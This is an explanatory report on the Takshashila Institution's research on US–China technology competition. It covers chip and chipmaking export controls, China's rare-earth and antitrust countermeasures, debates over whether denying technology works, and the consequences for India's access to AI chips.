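# The Takshashila Institution on US–China technology competition and export controls

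## Takshashila and the US and Chinese controls it studies

The Takshashila Institution is a public policy research centre in Bengaluru, India. Its researchers work on economic policy, defence, biology and mapping as well as technology. Since 2022 several of them have closely followed US efforts to keep advanced computer chips and chipmaking machines out of Chinese hands, and China's attempts to retaliate. The main US tool is the export control, a rule that bans the sale of listed goods, software or know-how abroad or requires a licence for it. When a government uses such rules to keep a rival from gaining a capability, Takshashila's researchers call it "technology denial". They write from the perspective of India, a third country that runs its AI on American hardware, distrusts China and has no say in either government's decisions.

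Most of this work comes from the Takshashila Institution's High-Tech Geopolitics Programme, which studies technology "from an Indian national interest perspective", according to the programme's page. Pranay Kotasthane, the institution's deputy director, chairs the programme. He and Abhiram Manchi wrote *When the Chips Are Down* (2023), a book on the geopolitics of semiconductors. The team also includes Nitin Pai, the institution's co-founder and director; Bharath Reddy, an associate fellow; and the research analysts Arindam Goswami and Lokendra Sharma. Ashwin Prasad works in a sister programme on military technology and outer space.

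Their longer papers appear as issue briefs, such as Kotasthane's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026), or as discussion documents, such as Amit Kumar's *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (2026). The rest is blog posts, newspaper columns and a newsletter called Technopolitik. According to a notice on the Takshashila Institution blog, the posts are individual standpoints, distinct from the institution's policy recommendations. Some are written jointly, such as a May 2025 piece by Reddy, Rijesh Panicker, Kotasthane and Prasad on the repeal of the AI Diffusion rule, a short-lived US scheme for rationing AI chips by country. Takshashila's authors don't all take the same line, and they differ noticeably on how much leverage rare earths give China.

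### Designing, making and packaging a chip

Engineers design a chip's circuit, which can contain billions of tiny switches, in specialised software known as electronic design automation (EDA). Many chip companies design chips but have no factories, including Nvidia, the American firm that designs most of the processors used for AI. A contract manufacturer, or foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China, then builds the circuit layer by layer on a disc of silicon. The hardest step is lithography, in which a machine projects the pattern onto the disc with light. Shorter wavelengths give finer patterns. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), but the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. Other plants then cut up the disc, test the pieces and seal each one in a package that connects it to the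 rest of the computer.

Anulekha Nandi, of the Observer Research Foundation in India, distinguishes logic chips, which carry out instructions, from memory chips, which store and retrieve data. An AI system needs both. Its main processor is a GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once, and it sits idle unless memory supplies data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips beside the processor, provides that speed. The industry also sorts chips by generation, or "node", and a lower number of nanometres means a more advanced node.

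A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can cut everyone else off. *Countering China's weaponisation of its manufacturing dominance*, from the blog Urbanomics, ranks Western chokepoints by how long they would take to replace. EUV lithography and leading-edge foundries would take more than a decade, while AI chips and EDA software would take less because Beijing is paying for substitutes. Kotasthane adds developers' habit of using CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its GPUs. They have written for it for over a decade, and switching is difficult even with another good chip. China's chokepoints are mostly at the other end of the supply chain, in refining the minerals used in chips, magnets and batteries.

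An American export ban would do little if it covered only goods shipped from the United States, because TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan and they can reach China without entering the US. The Foreign Direct Product Rule therefore extends US law to goods made abroad if their maker relied on specified American technology, software or equipment. The rule covers a great deal because American tools are used almost everywhere in chipmaking. According to Henry Farrell, a political scientist who writes the newsletter Programmable Mutter, the rule was obscure until the first Trump administration used it against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The Biden administration then used it far more widely, against Russia and later to restrict China's access to AI chips.

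### The American controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips such as Nvidia's A100. A year later it extended the restriction to other chips built on the same architectures. Kotasthane recounts that Nvidia responded by designing the H20, a processor it deliberately weakened so it could keep selling to Chinese customers.

The Commerce Department issued the next big package on 2 December 2024. It put high-bandwidth memory under control for the first time, along with certain software tools and keys, and extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to more foreign-made goods. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign bodies to which exports need a special licence. Of these, 136 were in China, two in South Korea and one each in Japan and Singapore. Officials review these licence applications with a "presumption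 of denial", so exporters must expect a refusal. Some of the rules came with long compliance dates and temporary licences, which Takshashila took as a sign that Washington had consulted industry.

*A Silicon Curtain*, a Takshashila Institution blog post on the package, concluded that technological competition between the two powers would last and get worse. It also concluded that the American aim of disrupting China's military modernisation ran through the whole policy, since a technical breakthrough can turn into a military one. The post argued that the listing of Japanese and South Korean firms suggested Washington would let friendships "fester" where core technology was at stake. Three names out of 140 were thin evidence for that inference, particularly as a company's address in Seoul or Tokyo is little guide to who owns it, but better evidence came later.

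The second Trump administration changed direction several times. In April 2025 it banned even the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion of unsold stock. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and trade talks with Beijing, it let sales resume. The Takshashila Institution's *Implications of H20 Sale Resumption to China* (2025), based on a researcher's answers to questions from CNBC, calls the reversal a turning point for technology denial. Its reasoning is mostly commercial. It argues that the sales would give China more time, but would also give American firms revenue for the next round of research. It adds that China could not easily replace Nvidia anyway, because CUDA locks in users the way Intel's ecosystem locked in developers and manufacturers, which let Intel dominate the processor market even though rival chips were technically just as good.

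That autumn the Commerce Department tightened controls again, extending its restrictions to subsidiaries of Chinese companies already subject to them, under the 50 per cent Affiliates Rule. China replied with curbs on rare earths, and in November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, the two governments made concessions to each other. In January 2026 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if it paid a 25 per cent surcharge to the US government. Kotasthane notes that by February Washington had approved a small number of sales, and it was unclear whether Chinese regulators would let the chips in.

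Kumar concluded in September 2026 that US policy had moved within two years from containing China to managing relations with it. He added that the Trump administration had both coerced Nvidia and let the company influence it. His first point fits poorly with a rule on AI chips bound for overseas data centres, which the administration issued on 16 November, the day Trump set off to meet Xi in China. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for US export licences. The rule targets Chinese firms that train their models in other countries' data centres, a practice that CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes as a loophole. It also covers some access to computing power at such sites, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries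 and Data Centers* (2026) explains, so a Chinese customer can fall under it without taking delivery of a chip.

Singapore's government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" and opened talks with US officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Ten days after the rule appeared, The National reported that Nvidia had stopped shipping chips to South-East Asia (*Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown*, 2026).

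The MATCH Act would go further, but it is still a bill. It targets chipmaking tools. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) lists among the targets immersion DUV machines, the most capable of the older generation, and support for equipment that Chinese factories already own. Allies would have 150 days to bring their controls into line. On 5 December 2026, 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that members of Congress were trying to add the bill to the annual defence authorisation act and pass it before the year-end recess. Foreign firms that did not comply would face penalties and limits on their access to the US market.

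ASML has the most to lose. China accounts for about a fifth of its sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the bill would cut its 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", a remark that Chinese state media highlighted in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The ASML case supports the warning about friendships in *A Silicon Curtain* much more strongly than the three Entity List names did, although a senior European official told reporters that the White House had described the bill as Congress's own initiative.

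### China's countermeasures

Kumar traces China's controls to the National Security Law of 2015, which defined security broadly enough to cover almost any economic question. He sorts the measures that followed into market restrictions, export controls, data restrictions and countermeasures. Throughout, he distinguishes denial, which permanently keeps a capability from a rival, from compellence, which inflicts economic pain until the rival changes its conduct. He classes American chip controls as denial and says Chinese controls began as compellence.

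China's early replies came in 2023. In March, its regulators opened a security review of Micron, an American memory maker, and in May they ordered operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its products. They gave no technical evidence, and Kumar thinks the timing revealed the motive. In July, Beijing began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two minor metals that chipmakers use. The slides of the Takshashila Institution's *The Geopolitics of Critical Minerals* list later steps: a ban on exporting rare-earth processing technology in December 2023, controls on antimony in September 2024, and a refusal in December 2024 to license exports of any of the three metals to the United States. Kumar reads the mineral controls as retaliation for the chip controls.

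In April 2025 Beijing extended the licensing system to seven rare earths, metals best known for their use in the strong, compact magnets of electric motors. Exporters need a separate licence for every shipment, and officials can refuse one without giving a reason. On 9 October, Beijing added five more elements and claimed authority over goods made wholly outside China by non-Chinese firms, if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent of their value. Kumar points out that this claim copied the American rules on foreign-made goods. According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Export Controls*, the October rules also banned rare earths for foreign military use by default. Camba (2025) argues in *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis* that the October step took Beijing from cautious signalling to active use of its control over a resource.

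Takshashila's quickest response, a blog post of 20 October titled *Seven Points Worth Thinking About China's Gameplay on Rare Earths* (2025), disputes what it calls the alarmist narrative that China holds a trump card and everyone else must comply. It argues that minerals differ from oil because a magnet stays in a car for years, so a cut in supply does not halt daily life, and that countries can stockpile and recycle minerals. Carmakers can also build motors without rare-earth magnets if they accept some loss of efficiency, speed or compactness. Prices had been too low to attract competitors outside China, and the restrictions would raise them. China itself imports over 90 per cent of its cobalt, nickel, chromium and manganese. The quantities are also tiny, as the United States bought only $170 million of rare earths in 2024 and its yearly gallium consumption would fit on one truck.

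Much of this is persuasive about the long run. The import figures are the weakest part, since they measure what buyers pay for the metal, not what they lose when a production line stops without it. The curbs had an effect within weeks. In Kumar's judgement, they eventually forced Washington to negotiate in November 2025, when Beijing suspended the October rules and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States for about a year. Later evidence gave the sceptics some support too. In *#157 Tech Geopolitics ICYMI*, an issue of Technopolitik from May 2026, Kotasthane pointed to the Australian company Lynas, which had begun refining heavy rare earths in Malaysia, reportedly the first commercial production outside China in twenty years. He saw this as a direct result of Chinese coercion, but granted that China still dominates processing.

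Soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese authorities told ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others to stop buying the chip, citing possible backdoors. By August, Nvidia had asked its suppliers to suspend production. The July post on the H20 argued that China would still need Nvidia, chiefly for systems it deploys abroad, where developers work in CUDA, but did not address the possibility that Beijing might refuse the chips at home. In his later issue brief, Kotasthane describes the order only as China's turn to impose restrictions.

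Kumar finds antitrust law the most inventive instrument. China's competition regulator, SAMR, can review a merger between two foreign companies if it affects the Chinese market, and SAMR alone decides whether it does. Since 2022 it has also been able to pause a review indefinitely, so a deal can collapse without a decision that the parties could appeal. Delay had already ended a deal in July 2018, when Qualcomm, an American chip designer, abandoned its $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP and paid NXP $2 billion. Eight of nine regulators had approved the purchase, but SAMR had not ruled by the final deadline.

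SAMR can also reopen old cases. In 2020 it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking firm Mellanox on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers. On 9 December 2024, a week after the American package, it began investigating whether Nvidia had broken that condition, which US controls had made impossible to meet. It issued a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, days before a round of trade talks. Kumar believes Beijing is holding the case open as a bargaining chip. The timing of the next investigation, into Qualcomm's Autotalks deal, fits his view. Bloomberg Law's *China Opens Antitrust Probe of Qualcomm's Autotalks Deal* (2025) dates it to 10 October, the day after the new rare-earth rules and shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet.

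The Nexperia dispute broke out in the same fortnight. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips, many of them for cars, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. The Dutch government seized control of it at the end of September 2025. Morningstar's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* describes the pressure behind the move, a warning from US officials that Nexperia would go on a trade blacklist unless its Chinese ownership ended. Beijing halted exports of Nexperia's chips on 4 October, and carmakers began to fear a shortage. Beijing lifted the halt on 9 November, and ten days later the Dutch suspended their order, according to a timeline from Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank. Takshashila's blog covered the dispute in *The Tussle Over Nexperia*. In Kumar's terms, the export halt looks like compellence, because it pressed the Dutch government to change course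 and Beijing did not try to keep the chips from carmakers for good.

By 2026 he thought Beijing also wanted to stop rivals from building alternatives, which he calls denial "by delay and dissuasion". He cites several new Chinese rules as evidence. China's catalogue of controlled technologies covers 132 items, which a Chinese company may not freely transfer even to its own foreign subsidiary. A decree of April 2026 lets Beijing punish foreigners who carry out extraterritorial measures it considers improper, so a firm such as ASML could break Chinese rules by obeying American ones. Another decree, in force since July, restricts outbound investment that would transfer know-how abroad.

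Kotasthane noticed a similar change in the case of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that Meta tried to buy. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, blocked the sale. Kotasthane took the choice of agency to mean that Beijing had stopped pretending the problem was competition and now regarded AI firms as national assets.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (October 2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. The proposal came six weeks after Kumar's paper. It extends to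 AI the policy he had described for batteries and rare earths, which keeps the know-how in China while the products are still sold abroad. According to ChinaTalk (October 2026), in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance until a final list takes effect.

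## Whether denying technology to China works

Takshashila's fullest treatment of this question is *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami 2026), a discussion document published in February. Goswami treats denial as a contest in which the target adapts, and he judges success by the denying country's goal, which may be to keep a technology from a rival permanently, to slow the rival down, or to get it to negotiate. The same controls can therefore achieve one goal and fail at another, and much of the disagreement about denying technology to China comes from people having different goals in mind.

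### Goswami's two matrices

The first matrix describes the countries that impose the controls. It crosses their hold on the supply chain with how well they cooperate.

| Supply-chain control | Cooperation | Goswami's name | Example | Expected effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Iron Gate | Nuclear technology | Maximum |
| High | Low | Fragile Bloc | US limits on supercomputer sales to India | Moderate |
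| Low | High | Paper Wall | The Australia Group's limits on biotechnology | Limited |
| Low | Low | Hollow Threat | US limits on encryption in the 1990s | Minimal |

Few countries make nuclear equipment, and the main ones coordinate their exports through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. American firms dominated supercomputing in the 1990s, but Washington acted mostly alone, so India could look for other partners while it built its own machines. Many large biotechnology suppliers joined the Australia Group, but laboratories in many places can make biological materials. Controls on encryption could not work, because any competent programmer can implement the mathematics and many governments disagreed with the American policy.

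The second matrix describes the target. It crosses the country's own research capacity with its access to other partners.

| Research capacity | Other partners | Goswami's name | Example | Expected resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Resilient Transformer | India's space programme | Maximum |
| High | Low | Determined Innovator | India's nuclear programme | Moderate |
| Low | High | Dependent Opportunist | Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes | Limited |
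| Low | Low | Vulnerable Dependent | North Korea's pursuit of advanced chipmaking | Minimal |

India's space agency developed its own rockets with selective help from Russia, and now competes for satellite launches on price. Pakistan got the technology it wanted from China and North Korea, but never learned to develop it independently. North Korea has neither laboratories nor willing partners, and relies on smuggled old chips and local production that is decades behind.

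Goswami then pairs cells from the two matrices. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful use. The supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which Goswami treats as an Iron Gate facing a Determined Innovator. Over the following decades India learned to enrich uranium, produce heavy water, design reactors and make fuel, but this greatly set back its other development goals. He thinks the India–US Civil Nuclear Agreement of 2008, which opened civilian nuclear trade to India, "basically admitted defeat". That is fair if the suppliers meant to stop India for good, but if they meant to slow it down, they had some success for 34 years. Goswami himself describes huge costs and delays.

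Goswami classes China as a Resilient Transformer in the case of the American chip controls, and the United States and its allies as a "Fragile Monopoly", his later name for the Fragile Bloc. They hold chokepoints such as ASML's EUV machines, but they don't cooperate smoothly. China has strong research, money for new factories and possible partners in Russia and elsewhere. Its huge home market also gives its chipmakers customers, which most earlier targets of denial lacked. Goswami expects China to reach parity within a decade, on a path like that of India's space programme but much faster.

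He rates controls on AI itself lower, nearer to a Paper Wall, because algorithms and trained models are easier to move than machines. Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, and no government could recall them.

Only one of his pairings ends in a clear win for the denying side. Iraq sought nuclear technology in the 1980s without real laboratories or partners, and failed. But intelligence operations and military intervention helped stop the program, so the case is weak evidence of what export controls can do alone.

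### Decision rules and forecasts

Goswami uses the matrices to derive a procedure for governments considering controls. They should start by assessing the technology, and consider denial only if it is highly critical. They and their allies should hold about 70 per cent of world production capacity, and if they don't, they should build a coalition first. The expected benefits should be more than twice the costs.

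The type of control then depends on the target's research capacity. Goswami recommends a comprehensive ban against a weak target and a ban on a few critical components against a middling one. Against a strong target, he would limit controls on emerging technologies to 5–7 years and offer incentives to cooperate. He says officials should review the policy quarterly and yearly, watching the target's patents, research spending and foreign partnerships. If the target makes a breakthrough and the controls' benefits no longer justify their costs, he says officials should phase them out or change strategy.

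Goswami thinks Washington chose the right technology and brought in the right allies, but then settled for static bans. The policy has changed direction often, so "static" is an odd description. His complaint makes more sense as a criticism of why the policy changed, since lobbying and trade talks, rather than evidence of how China was adapting, drove many of the changes.

In his main forecast, the chip controls bring large tactical gains for 3–5 years, while China struggles to make advanced chips. By 2030, he expects Chinese chips to trail the best Western ones but to be adequate for most civilian and military uses. Within a decade, he expects China to be a largely independent and competitive rival, and the world's technology market to have split permanently. He adds that denial is pushing China toward alternatives to conventional silicon, such as photonic processors, which compute with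 light. If one succeeded, denial would have left China stronger than before.

These forecasts rely on a framework whose thresholds Goswami admits are illustrative, and he says governments should derive their own from data. The results depend heavily on where the thresholds are set. He puts China's share of world production of the minerals it restricts at 60–80 per cent, so a 70 per cent threshold could imply either that Beijing should go ahead or that it should find allies first.

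He also gives no rule for combining the matrices. Their four cells each make sixteen possible pairings, and he works through four. When an Iron Gate meets a Determined Innovator, the denying countries should have a lasting advantage under the first matrix, but the target has a moderate chance of overcoming them under the second. The framework does not resolve this conflict, so the reader can tell who won only from the historical record.

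When Goswami pairs the matrices, he puts the chip controls under low cooperation. In his forecasts, however, he writes that they at first seem to belong in the strongest cell, because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea had joined in. He adds that this apparent strength hides weaknesses that will grow. The two placements would be consistent if allied cooperation had weakened since 2022, but he does not argue that it has. The Dutch government's resistance to the MATCH Act, a bill that would tighten controls on chipmaking tools, is better evidence of low cooperation than anything in his paper.

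India supplies the example in three of the eight cells, and its nuclear and space programmes are famous because they succeeded. No case study covers a country that gave up its nuclear ambitions because it could not buy the equipment, though such a case would count in favour of denial. CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, appears only as the forerunner of a later arrangement. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), by contrast, examines CoCom for lessons about controls on China.

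Even the Indian cases are less uniform than Goswami's conclusions suggest. By his account, India had few supercomputing strengths and few alternative suppliers when Washington restricted exports after the 1998 nuclear tests, which would make it a Vulnerable Dependent. India's National Supercomputing Mission began only in 2015. It has since deployed 37 machines, with about half of their content made in India, but Goswami concedes that the country still has a long way to go. Such a long lag suggests that denial worked in this case.

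### Kotasthane's broken link

Kotasthane argues in his April 2026 issue brief that denying China computing power does not deny it AI capability. He writes that American policy assumes it does, and so tries to deny China computing power by withholding advanced chips and the tools to make them.

He grants that the controls held back China's chipmaking. Without EUV machines, SMIC is stuck at 7 nanometres, while TSMC has moved to 3 and below. But Chinese AI kept advancing. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, became competitive with the leading labs. China is among the largest contributors of open-weight models and has roughly half the world's AI researchers. Huawei had its second-highest revenue ever in 2025 and spent a record 192.3 billion yuan on research and development.

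His explanation is that the controls restricted chips, which are only one ingredient, and Chinese firms compensated with others. They can use abundant electricity to run larger numbers of less efficient chips. Their engineers save computation through better algorithms, such as mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model processes any given piece of text.

Kotasthane concedes that the controls perhaps gained the United States two to three years in leading-edge chips, and that at least some Chinese AI firms are probably short of computing power. He also allows that restricting the best lithography machines "might still make limited strategic sense", though he thinks restricting chips does not. *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of broad controls, similarly argues that joint limits with Japan and the Netherlands on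 chipmaking equipment slow China far more effectively than blanket bans on chips.

The Huawei figures add little, since the company also sells phones and telecoms equipment. The models are much better evidence, but they may reflect continued access to American chips rather than an ability to do without them. According to Kotasthane's own notes, DeepSeek trained its best-known models on hardware equivalent to the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limits and Washington restricted in 2023. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, relays a report from The Information that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that those chips played a vital role in training Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026.

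So Chinese labs showed that they could get computing power despite a ban on importing chips. DeepSeek's results do support Kotasthane's point about efficiency, because its engineers had to work around the limits of their hardware. But no leading Chinese lab had yet had to do without Nvidia, so whether Chinese labs could match the frontier without good chips had hardly been tested.

### The case for buying time

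Even supporters of controls accept some of Kotasthane's account. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire agrees that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. But he draws the opposite conclusion, that if hardware is the only advantage the Americans have left, they should not sell it.

McGuire compares the published product plans of Nvidia and Huawei. In late 2025 the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and by 2027 they would be seventeen times as powerful. Huawei plans to compensate by making more chips, so McGuire multiplies performance by quantity. He assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates of its finished output, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even on these assumptions, Huawei's total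 computing power would be about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

Later reporting supports him so far. Parekh puts Nvidia's output for 2026 at more than 25 times Huawei's, which places Huawei just under McGuire's figure of 4 per cent. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's output at less than 1 per cent of the total for all its American competitors.

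Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that a temporary lead could matter a great deal. He calls chips and chipmaking tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". He writes that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building extremely capable AI will probably fall within those years. Each generation of AI can help to build the next, so whoever leads at that point may pull further ahead. He fears that an authoritarian state might build such AI first and use it for surveillance, propaganda and conquest.

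Amodei told the World Economic Forum the same month that the United States was "many years ahead" in chipmaking, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reported, and compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His company competes with Chinese labs, so he has a commercial interest in restricting those sales, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang has one in allowing them.

Kotasthane rejects the nuclear comparison. He sees AI as a general-purpose technology and thinks being first with a particular model changes little because others soon catch up. He cites Mythos, a model whose release Anthropic delayed because it could attack software. The Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 soon launched a system of its own.

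The two sides roughly agree on the length of the delay and disagree mainly about how much it matters. Kotasthane puts it at two to three years. McGuire estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make on its own in any year before 2028 or 2029. The estimates measure different things, but both imply a delay of a few years. That could be decisive if Amodei is right about the next few years, but if AI advances steadily and others can copy each step, it is a modest gain in exchange for lost sales and a more determined rival.

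There is less disagreement about the long run. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, published in September by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Goswami similarly forecasts early gains followed by Chinese adaptation. He also makes a stronger claim, that denial speeds up China's drive for independence. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours controls, objects that Beijing has been funding a domestic chip industry since 2014, long before the 2022 restrictions. This shows that the controls did not start the drive, but they could still have accelerated it.

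### The evidence of late 2026

The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres cut Chinese labs off from much of the computing power they had been using abroad. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, cite an estimate by Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, that such centres provide about 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had expected this overseas capacity to almost triple during 2027, to the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips.

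Chinese companies were open about their concern. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the loss of access "sets everyone back in China" and could make a future model take longer to develop. Alibaba warned that it might scale back its long-term data centre plans. According to Parekh, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

Domestic factories can't fill the gap quickly. SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst whom Kok and colleagues interviewed. This counts against, or at least complicates, Goswami's forecast that Chinese chips will be good enough for most purposes by 2030. In late 2026, the more pressing problem is that there are too few of them. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is even more ambitious than Goswami. CSIS's *DeepSeek,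 Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that he aims for more than 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain by 2028.

DeepSeek researchers estimate, according to Parekh, that the best Chinese models are only about three to six months behind the best American ones. This is the strongest evidence for Kotasthane's side, given how few advanced chips China makes. In October the same researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months, because they were worried about losing distillation rather than about chips. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and OpenAI and Anthropic began policing it much more aggressively in September.

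This makes the coming year an imperfect test. If the gap stays at a few months through 2027, Kotasthane will have been right about the last link, and for better reasons than he had in April. If it widens, it will be hard to separate the effect of the chip controls from that of the crackdown on distillation.

### How far the market has split

Goswami's boldest forecast is that denial's most lasting effect will be to divide the world's technology market permanently, with China leading one bloc that includes Russia and possibly Iran. In an earlier Takshashila paper, *High-technology Geopolitics in the Post-pandemic World*, Kotasthane seems to disagree, writing that globalisation had made any large-scale economic decoupling "unfeasible". Kotasthane presented the paper on 8 February 2023, four months after the first big package of chip controls.

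The contradiction is smaller than it looks. In the same passage, he wrote that governments were willing to bear the costs of decoupling in high technology, and that decoupling might extend to materials, machines, people and ideas, taking a path that would differ by technology. He and Goswami therefore agree that technology can split while ordinary trade goes on, but they differ on how general and how permanent the split will be.

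China is well advanced in replacing American AI chips with its own. Nvidia had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Hutong's analyst. By autumn 2026 Huawei's Eric Xu was claiming that the company's Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though Huawei admitted that figures on Nvidia's share were hard to collect. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China. Goswami had predicted that the chip industry's interest in sales would ultimately prevail over security concerns, but so far it has not.

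Chinese AI software is also moving to domestic chips. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to a new model from the AI company SenseTime by the day of its release. That makes CUDA less attractive, at least to customers inside China. Investors expect the trend to continue, and Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) describes a surge in the shares of Huawei's suppliers.

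Some of the evidence for Chinese self-sufficiency is weaker than it appears. The memory maker CXMT's third-quarter revenue rose 613 per cent from a year earlier, which Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, presents as progress towards self-sufficiency. But the company's chief executive attributed the rise partly to higher prices during a worldwide memory shortage. American denial is also not the only cause of the split. Beijing has urged firms to buy Chinese chips and withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite. Goswami's matrices do not include the case in which the target refuses technology that the other side is willing to sell.

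AI models have not split in the same way. Parekh notes that Chinese models led worldwide usage in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among models from many companies. Developers abroad can use these models without buying Chinese chips, so the two countries' hardware could separate almost completely while their models still compete for the same customers. That is closer to the uneven decoupling Kotasthane described in 2023 than to Goswami's two blocs.

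## What the rivalry does to India's access to chips, models and minerals

### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which set chip controls for almost the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 trusted allies, among them Britain and Japan, could buy advanced AI chips without limit. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy none. India was in the second tier, where buyers needed permission and faced limits on quantity. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Washington had accepted that it could not police every sale, so it tried to reduce the number of spare chips that might reach China.

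Much of the Indian discussion was about a limit of 50,000 GPUs. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, replied that this limit applied to only one of four ways Indian companies could get chips. They counted in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Route | H100-equivalents allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| National Validated End User authorisation | For each company, 100,000 by 2025, 270,000 by 2026 and 320,000 by 2027 | US security standards and no reliance on Chinese suppliers |
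| One-time export licences | For the whole country, 50,000 until 2027, or 100,000 with a US–India agreement | First come, first served |
| Licence exemption | For each company, 1,700 a year | No frontier AI development |
| General Validated End User authorisation | No figure | A scheme from 2007 whose status under the rule was unclear |

The limits applied to processing power, so a company could deploy only about 43,500 of Nvidia's B200s in 2025, because each is more than twice as powerful as an H100. That was still a lot of computing power. According to the Takshashila Institution post, the largest publicly known AI cluster, xAI's Colossus, had 100,000 H100s, while the Indian government planned to deploy 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs nationwide.

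The economist Ajay Shah also thought the rule would do India little harm. In *New restrictions on AI chips into India but growth remains unaffected*, he pointed out that Indian firms could still rent servers abroad and freely buy weaker chips such as the H20. He added that approved American companies could place up to 7 per cent of their chips in India, a route missing from Sahu and Rao's list.

Kotasthane's April 2026 brief nevertheless says that the rule would have capped India's imports at 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027. A KPMG partner told Business Today (2026) that this was the "effective cap". This is wrong as a summary of the rule, and it conflicts with a May 2025 post that Kotasthane co-wrote, which said India could have bought all the chips it wanted for the next few years. The figure is easier to defend as an estimate of what India could count on, because the largest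 quotas depended on an authorisation that Sahu and Rao thought the US would not grant without assurances from India.

Demand was also growing fast. An American chip executive quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected India to reach the cap soon, since about 17,000 next-generation chips would use it up. According to Business Today, by June 2026 the government's IndiaAI Mission was building a network of more than 38,000 GPUs, over twice the highest figure in the earlier plan.

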